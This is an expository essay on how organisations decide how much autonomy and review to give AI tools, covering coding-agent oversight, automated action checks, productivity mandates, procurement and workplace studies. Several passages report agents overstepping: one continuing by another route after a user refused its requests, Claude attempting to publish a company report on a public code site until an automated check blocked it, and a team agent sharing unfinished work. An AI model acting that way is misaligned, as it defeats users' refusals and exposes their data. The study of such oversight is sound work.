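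How closely developers reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that person to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A single approval rule for both jobs would either slow down the prototype for little benefit or let unread code into the larger system.

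The developers also took shortcuts. Many assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that the code was correct because it passed the tests. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit".

The first shortcut makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring. A developer can reject a bad plan, approve a better one and still miss that the agent departed from it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and missed errors were not counted. The interviews are more useful for identifying where supervision might fail than for estimating how often it does.

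### An automated check in place of the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows most actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Larger organisations had to opt in at first, and their administrators can turn the check off.

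Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined sessions from real use in May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

The reported percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 10,000 with the automated check, the automated check would have more harmful sessions (about 7, compared with about 6) despite its lower reported percentage. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose which setting to work under, and an AI model graded the harm.

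Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts, since customers get more from an agent they can leave running. It advertises that business customers who adopted the automated check produce about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Customers whose output was already increasing may have been the most likely to adopt it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argued in February against regulations that would require approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The testers' poor performance supports that argument, but Anthropic commissioned that study too.

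Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, also uses an automated reviewer for actions that its other safeguards don't cover. The reviewer blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks, and about 7 percent of chats in this mode include at least one interruption for the user. Users see far fewer prompts, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the reviewer let through.

Even with an automated check in place, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could let the check handle routine commands and require an engineer to approve anything that affects a customer database. The engineer would see far fewer approval prompts, and each would be more likely to deserve attention.

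### A target to double output

Usage mandates are meant to prevent under-use, and several companies have adopted strict ones. The online shopping company Shopify calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a mid-sized software company that set a numerical target.

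In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. Productivity was measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's shared code, so the target was for output rather than tool use. The company paid for the tools and didn't limit their use, so engineers had few practical obstacles to using them.

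A study by He and colleagues used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

The increase was gradual. A developer's output changed little when the target was announced, rose by about 12 percent when the developer began using AI, and kept rising with further use. The researchers' preferred estimate is that adoption and accumulated use together raised a developer's output by about 46 percent. The rest of the increase came from company-wide changes, which might include better AI models. Productive developers also tend to use the tools more, so some of the apparent benefit of long use may reflect that tendency instead.

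The target may have reduced under-use by persuading people to try the tools, since many developers started using Claude Code soon afterwards. But everybody received the target on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and He and colleagues don't claim to have measured its effect. They cite interview research by Miller and colleagues (2026) on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers demand more output without giving staff time to learn the tools, which undermines the gains the managers want.

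Engineers here don't seem to have split single pieces of work into several pull requests, though a target like this also gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure how much the new code was worth to customers.

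The same target was much harder to reach in some jobs than in others. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases the increase was about 12 percent, which could have been chance. The newer code used more modern technology, so its age may not explain the difference. An engineer who maintains a system from 2012 could use AI sensibly and still fall well short of doubling their output. A manager who judged everyone by that target might mistake this for under-use and press the engineer to accept more of the tool's suggestions.

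### Who reviewed the extra code

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 percent. The proportion of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse.

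These measures would miss slower or less visible harm. Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices the problem and decides that undoing it is the best solution. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and code that works today may be very hard to modify later. The study had no data on outages or how easy the code was to maintain. The merge rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are, and review at the company changed a great deal.

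The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Combining the growth in volume with these shares gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work.

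| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed increased about ninefold. A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have checked it properly, since a small, clear change may need no comment. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had limited attention and dealt with the extra work mostly by approving it without comment.

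Some reviewers evidently looked closely at AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. The company reduced the resulting queue partly by letting more code through without a human reviewer, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

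The mandate therefore probably helped reduce under-use among people writing code while increasing the risk of over-reliance among people reviewing it. The company couldn't detect this from its target, which counted an unread pull request the same as a carefully examined one. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

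The data came from one company with generous budgets, a lot of new code and managers enthusiastic about AI. He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry. A company that set the same target with older code or fewer tools might see a smaller increase in output, and its engineers might be more tempted to game the count.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in March 2026, and the company reportedly responded by tightening its rules on AI-assisted code. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note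 that listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the factors contributing to recent incidents.

Amazon denied much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of these incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The briefing note is good evidence that somebody at Amazon was worried about AI-assisted changes, but whether the sign-off rule existed is still disputed.

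Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes Amazon as saying that, in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. If so, the engineer relied too much on AI advice, and a rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have caught the problem. A broader rule on AI-assisted changes might have caught it, provided the engineer mentioned where the advice came from and the senior colleague knew that the wiki was wrong.

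A sign-off rule would also need enough senior engineers to carry it out. If one senior engineer approved the work of six junior colleagues, and their output rose as it did at the company with the doubling target, monthly approvals would rise from about 127 to 266. Without more time for reviewing, the senior engineer might well approve most changes without comment, in which case the rule would add little protection.

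### Restrictions and workarounds

People often accept firm restrictions on what an agent may access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. An employer that banned both would be forbidding access that many of its staff wouldn't grant anyway. The ban could still be useful, because some participants in Yan's experiment approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

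A ban on all file deletion would cause more trouble, because it would block a lot of harmless work. It would stop an agent from deleting a temporary file it had just created, as well as the only copy of a customer's records. Only 23 percent of respondents would never let an agent delete files, although 69 percent were less willing to allow deletion than other actions. More than half of respondents wanted finer control over what agents could do.

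Restricting one action may also fail to prevent the result the user fears. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt. A rule against sending company documents to public sites would cover every such route, rather than only the one command a user refuses. The broader rule would also fit Cherns's preference for specifying results over methods.

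People also work around strict rules. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, but it illustrates how a strict rule can leave an organisation with less control than a looser one that people will follow.

A complete ban on AI tools is harder to assess from usage records, because staff who break it will probably use personal accounts that their employer can't see. The company that He and colleagues studied encouraged AI use, yet even there some code was labelled as AI-written without usage logs for the tools involved. After a ban, an employer's records might show that AI use had fallen to zero when some staff had switched from approved tools to personal accounts. The ban would then cause under-use among staff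 who obeyed it and leave any over-reliance among the others unsupervised.

None of these studies followed an organisation that banned AI tools, so they can't show how many people comply with a ban. Surveys of unapproved use could err in either direction, because employees have a reason to deny breaking a rule and a company that sells monitoring software has a reason to publicise a high figure. An employer considering a ban could survey staff anonymously before and after it takes effect, asking whether they use AI and for which tasks. If people kept using AI for the same tasks on their own accounts, the ban would have reduced the employer's knowledge of AI use more than the use itself.

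## How organisations decide how much to automate

Managers who ban an AI tool or set a target for its use can usually give a technical or financial reason. That reason is often true but incomplete, because a new tool also changes who controls the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives an extreme example. In the 1880s, the owner of a Chicago reaping-machine factory installed equipment that made worse castings than his skilled moulders did, at a higher cost, because he wanted to break their union. Once the union had gone, he stopped using the equipment. Anyone who saw only the production figures would think the factory had tried a bad technology and sensibly abandoned it.

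### Machine tools and paper mills

Most decisions to automate have more mixed motives. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied how American manufacturers automated machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers could choose between two methods. Under record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. Under numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers. Record-playback depended on the machinist's skill, but numerical control moved much of that skill into an office.

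Noble drew on archives and interviews to argue that managers preferred numerical control partly because it promised them more power over how machinists worked. There was also a good technical case for it. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the early development, wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces that machinists could hardly cut accurately by hand. But this explains the choice better for aircraft than for ordinary machine shops, where most parts were simpler. Noble also found that managers gained less control than they had hoped, because skilled people still had to correct faulty tapes and adjust for worn tools.

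For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff interviewed and observed people in workplaces that were introducing computers, including paper mills. Mill operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now sat in control rooms and judged it from figures on a screen. The computers automated tasks and also produced a detailed record of the whole process. Managers could share this record with operators and let them act on it, but Zuboff found that many were reluctant to do so, because their authority rested partly on knowing more than the people they supervised.

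The same computers could therefore support very different autonomy rules. However, it is hard to tell from interviews whether managers withheld information to protect their position or because they doubted operators would use it well. Operators were also still learning the systems, so some of the problems they described may have been temporary.

In *What Machines Can't Do*, Thomas (1994) studied how four successful manufacturers chose and justified technologies. He interviewed nearly 300 people, from executives and engineers to shop-floor workers and union representatives. He describes an aircraft company that wanted a financial case before it would fund a new machining system, so the engineers who supported the system "finessed" its expected return on investment before presenting it to senior managers.

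This makes technical framing harder to recognise from documents. An auditor who read the engineers' proposal might conclude that the company had considered only performance and cost, when the engineers had used the figures partly to win approval for something they already wanted. They may still have been right about the machine. All four companies were successful, so internal politics doesn't necessarily lead to bad technology.

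According to Edwards and Ramirez (2016), the dominant view in research on work is that society shapes technology's effects. They quote a 1985 article by Sabel and Zeitlin, who concluded that politics would decide how engineers designed new machines. De Winter and Dodou, by contrast, think that organisations automate primarily for performance. Both views could be correct about different parts of the decision. A mill might install computers because they make paper more cheaply, and its managers might then restrict access to the data to keep their authority.

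### Buying AI for a public office

Public agencies buy most of their AI tools from companies, so officials often make the main decisions before the staff who will use a tool have seen it. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 agency decision-makers and ran design exercises with them. The decision-makers recognised that they had more power than frontline staff and the communities their agencies served, and that their knowledge differed from that of these groups. They wanted more practical help with involving them. Managers who leave caseworkers out of a decision may therefore want to consult them but have no established way to do so.

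Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. A large purchase usually went through a formal competition, in which officials scored companies' proposals and lawyers negotiated a contract. But many AI tools never went through this process. City departments could buy anything under a certain price with a government purchasing card, accept free tools, or join a contract that another government had already negotiated.

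A procurement director explained that the price limits were meant to sort projects by risk. This may work for office furniture, but an AI tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A city that reviews every purchase over $10,000 would examine a $12,000 program that plans when to mow the parks, but not a free chatbot that a caseworker uses to summarise evidence of child neglect.

The price limit is itself a rigid rule with a reasonable purpose. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that standard procedures made purchasing more efficient and helped to prevent corruption. The rule causes trouble because cities wrote it for other goods and now apply it to AI. No official decided that caseworkers should use free chatbots without supervision, so neither a technical judgement nor a power struggle explains how much freedom the tool has in such a case.

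When IT staff did review a tool, they usually asked whether it was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. Those questions suit ordinary software, but they don't cover how often an AI tool is wrong. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of invented information with the supplier. Cities with an established privacy programme asked more about how suppliers had collected their data, so two cities could reach different decisions about the same tool because of policies they had adopted years earlier for another purpose.

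The seven cities don't represent American local government as a whole. Johnson and colleagues found them through professional contacts, and large cities were over-represented. They also interviewed no suppliers, who might have described the negotiations differently.

### How authority shifts as people work with a tool

People who build or explain an AI tool can gain authority that was not in the purchase contract. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) cites earlier research on automated public decisions in which discretion moved from officials to software developers. For example, a developer who chooses the score at which a program flags a benefits claim also decides how many people an official will investigate.

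Authority can also return to the people a tool was supposed to replace. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years observing the development of a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers at first wanted to keep recruitment experts' opinions out of the system so that it would learn only from data, but they needed the experts to make the results relevant to hiring. The two groups eventually settled on combining the system's predictions with the experts' knowledge.

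*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how the Dutch police introduced a system that predicted where crime would occur. The study draws on 31 months of observing the intelligence officers who presented the system's predictions to police managers. At first the officers passed the predictions on. They then started to interpret them, although they couldn't find out how the system had produced them, and eventually replaced some with their own judgement.

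Police managers might therefore have thought they were following an algorithm when they were partly following the officers' judgement. Discarding predictions may have been under-use if the predictions were good, or a sensible correction if they were poor. The study examined how the officers' role developed, so it can't show which. But it does show that a rule about who receives a prediction can matter as much as one about who may overrule it.

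*Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports a similar change at a large public institution, based on 30 interviews with managers and analysts. Analysts who worked inside a department and combined technical skills with other expertise gained influence. Tensions arose among these analysts, operational managers and the analysts who served the whole organisation.

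### Why engineers limit their agents

Engineers who build AI agents explain their decisions mainly in technical terms. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents that organisations were using or piloting (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the 60 practitioners who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent said it took fewer than five.

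Sixteen of the 20 teams also made their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people set in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. It can complete each task alone but can't change the overall plan.

The engineers said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took too much time. They accepted less capable agents in return for more control and reliability. In the survey, 38 percent ranked technical performance, which included reliability, as their main challenge, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance.

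An organisation might limit how many steps an agent takes without a check because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices its own mistakes. If errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90) and 50 steps about 61 percent of the time. A team that wants at least a 90 percent chance of success would bring in a person after ten steps, while a team that accepts 80 percent could wait until step 22. Engineers can measure the success rate per step in tests, but somebody has to decide what overall chance of success is acceptable. That decision depends on how much harm an error would do, who would bear it and how long a check takes.

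Some of the engineers' other reasons also involved the organisation. In five cases, older systems and the company's security or compliance requirements restricted what the agent could do. Teams often released agents to colleagues before customers, because mistakes inside the company did less damage and experts were available to catch them. Agents that dealt with the public had tighter limits, since errors could lose the company money and trust. These are good reasons, but a test of the agent's accuracy wouldn't have revealed them.

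Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks and events for people who build agents. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed rates for all agents. Their sample also leaves out agents that teams abandoned before a pilot. If some of those agents had equally tight limits, the limits may not explain why the others succeeded.

The interviews took place when models were less capable than they are now, so the engineers' explanation can be tested. If unreliable models were the main reason for the limits, teams should have loosened the limits as models improved. If the same systems still stop after ten steps, fear of blame, compliance rules or habit may matter more than the engineers said. Teams may also keep people involved as a lasting design principle, as Pan and colleagues suggest.

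### What workers and managers describe

People who work with AI tools talk more about who has to answer for the result than about accuracy. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) visited 16 people at their workplaces to see them demonstrate the systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or jobs that an AI system helped to organise.

The doctors used AI to suggest diagnoses or mark possible problems on scans, but made the final decision themselves. The bank staff worked with systems that approved or refused loans, and had to explain the decisions to customers. One banker said that customers asked her why the system had refused them. Others described applicants who had gone bankrupt after medical bills or a natural disaster. These bankers thought the system had missed important context, but they could do little to correct it.

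Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain responsible for outcomes that the AI now largely decides. Making the AI accurate isn't enough to remove the mismatch. For example, staff at a bank with a very accurate lending model could still be unable to tell a customer what to change before applying again.

In management, the AI's recommendation became the expected choice. A recruiting director said that their team usually followed it, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Even without a written policy against overrides, colleagues' expectations can make rejecting a recommendation harder than accepting it, much as having to fill in a long form does. By contrast, doctors' colleagues expected them to question the AI.

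The same interviews also include a good argument for firm rules. A supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's plan disrupted everyone else's work. A worker can make a reasonable choice about her own task and still cause a shortage further along the supply chain. Staff at one restaurant or shop chain, however, followed the automated schedule for a while after each inspection and then drifted back to their own arrangements, because they disliked the schedule and didn't know how it assigned jobs. If the employer had explained the assignments and let staff challenge repeated ones, it might have gained more cooperation without giving up a common schedule.

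Each role in this study came from a different field, so the differences between roles may partly reflect differences between medicine, banking and management. Each group had only five or six people, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common those problems are.

Senior managers describe their own discretion more confidently. For *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis collected written answers from 122 senior professionals at large Italian organisations. The respondents said they kept control by interpreting the AI's output before acting on it, by overriding it, and by taking moral responsibility for the decision. About 10 percent of those invited took part, and nearly 88 percent of participants had advanced experience of AI. Executives who felt that AI had taken over their decisions may have been less likely to reply, or to admit it.

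A person's rank probably affects how rigid a rule feels. A chief executive can ignore a forecast without asking permission, but a bank clerk's software may not let them override one. The people who set autonomy rules seldom work under them, so they may underestimate how restrictive the rules are.

Staff also decide for themselves whether to use a tool that their employer has bought, a choice that *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats separately from the purchase. In interviews with 16 people who knew how AI was used in law, medicine, journalism or public services, participants mentioned liability, workload and colleagues' opinions as well as the tool's quality. One legal specialist said that using ChatGPT for legal work had become slightly shameful, but a clinician at a hospital that had introduced its own secure language model saw growing interest.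 An employer's approval may reduce under-use by making a tool respectable, without requiring anyone to use it.

### An agent as a member of the team

Another problem arises when an agent joins a team's conversations, because one person's setting affects everybody. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams used over five months at a large technology company. It could read shared documents, join group chats, report software bugs and arrange meetings, often without anyone asking it to. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, including some who liked the agent and some who didn't.

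People who felt they had chosen the agent were more patient with its mistakes. One compared it to a puppy they didn't yet trust but enjoyed experimenting with. Another participant, who felt the company had imposed the agent, resented its contributions. Yet every team member had signed a consent form, and each team could decide whom the agent was allowed to message privately. One participant couldn't remember anybody agreeing to private messages. A team administrator may have chosen the setting without discussing it, in which case most of the team never used the discretion they had been given.

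Participants thought that an agent should earn its autonomy, as a new colleague does, so some teams gave it only minor tasks in internal chats, where they could easily correct it. This resembles graduated autonomy, except that the team decides when to relax the limits. But participants also noticed a weakness in the comparison. The agent was very good at some jobs and very bad at others, so its success with debugging gave little reason to trust it with a sensitive conversation.

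The evidence for letting teams choose is only suggestive. No team was randomly assigned to have a say, and people who found the agent annoying may have been more likely to remember it as being imposed on them. The interviewers hadn't built the agent, but they worked for the same company as the people who had.

### Why the answer depends on who is interviewed

Individually, these studies could support opposite conclusions about whether organisations make technical decisions, partly because the researchers interviewed different kinds of people.

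| People interviewed | What they deal with every day | Reasons they tend to give |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build agents | Failed tests, slow responses, unpredictable plans | Reliability and control |
| City staff who buy or review AI | Prices, contracts, suppliers | Purchasing rules and lack of bargaining power |
| Staff who work under AI decisions | Customers, schedules, supervisors | Responsibility without authority |
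| Senior managers | Choices they must defend | Their own judgement |
| Members of teams that share an agent | Interruptions, private information | Consent and trust |

Each group knows most about the part of the decision it handles. An engineer may never learn that the legal department asked for a human approval step because it feared a lawsuit. A bank clerk may assume that managers removed her discretion to gain power, when they did so because a test had shown that clerks' exceptions led to more unpaid loans.

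The researchers' questions also affect which reasons they find. Pan and colleagues asked about system design, evaluation and deployment, so they heard a lot about reliability. Lee and colleagues compared their interviews by asking who made each decision, who could contest it and who had to explain it, so differences in authority were likely to stand out. Neither approach is wrong, but reasons related to authority are easier to miss with the first, and reasons related to reliability with the second.

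Thomas's method is a partial remedy, because he interviewed people at several levels of the same companies. A similar study of AI could take one autonomy rule, collect emails and test results from before it was adopted, and interview the engineers, managers and staff involved. It could also check whether people reconsidered the rule when the facts changed. If the tool became much more accurate and nobody reconsidered the rule, accuracy probably wasn't the main reason for it.

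On present evidence, decisions about how much to automate seem rarely to be purely technical. Technical reasons can still be genuine, since an unreliable agent needs checking regardless of anyone's interests. The remaining choices, such as how many errors to accept and who should explain them, depend on values and responsibilities that accuracy tests can't measure.

### From purchase to revision

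No study here follows one rule from start to finish, so the usual sequence has to be pieced together from several organisations. Some organisations may skip a stage or repeat it.

Buying an AI tool commits an organisation to more than most buyers realise. Cities generally had to sign a contract before using a supplier's system, and three of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted the terms after a tool had caused harm. One city discovered that its contract covered only five support calls. A reviewer's authority also mattered. When a supplier called basic information about its model's performance proprietary, one IT director was able to block the purchase because city policy required her approval. Elsewhere, a purchase could go ahead even if a reviewer raised the same objection. Suppliers also added some AI to software that cities already used, without any new purchase.

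Next, somebody chooses the default settings, often without thinking of them as a policy. The team agent's developers deliberately made it very active, whereas most of the engineers in Pan and colleagues' study began with narrow limits. Lee and colleagues found that organisations often introduced AI for productivity or coordination and let workers' new roles emerge afterwards. A default can therefore turn a caseworker into a nominal check without anyone intending it. The evidence for this stage is fairly good on what the defaults were, but weaker on who chose them and what alternatives they considered.

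Staff then adjust the rule in practice, with or without permission. The Dutch intelligence officers replaced predictions, and the chain's workers returned to their own schedule. Radiologists who questioned an AI's findings and the nurses who telephoned doctors about sepsis warnings also developed routines that could not have been predicted from the tools' accuracy. Managers seldom see these changes in a policy document. If the adjustments work well, a manager may credit the rule and enforce it more strictly, which would stop staff from making the adjustments that made it work.

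An incident brings the arrangement to managers' attention. In one team, the agent shared a link to a colleague's unfinished poster before they were ready to show it. In another, it tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs. A city employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. These incidents were minor compared with Robodebt or the Patriot shootdowns, and most like them probably never lead to an inquiry. Staff may also deal with them privately. Some participants in Qadri and colleagues' study moved sensitive conversations to chats that the agent couldn't read, so their managers could have mistaken the lack of further incidents for success.

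Finally, the organisation may revise the rule, though its existing contract and software limit what it can change. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but other cities couldn't turn off AI features in software they depended on. Three of the seven cities created a separate AI review that could cover the free and cheap tools their purchasing rules had missed, which addressed that gap more directly than banning one product would have.

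A revision can also replace one rigid rule with another. To protect privacy, the team agent's developers stopped it from using anything it learned in a private conversation when it acted in the group. Some participants found that this made it less useful. One pointed out that a good programme manager often hears something in confidence and uses it to guide the team without repeating it. The developers couldn't easily write that kind of discretion into software, and participants admitted that even engineers sometimes misjudged what they could share. The strict separation may still have been the best choice available, but it hindered people who wanted the agent to coordinate their work and mainly helped those who worried about what it might reveal.
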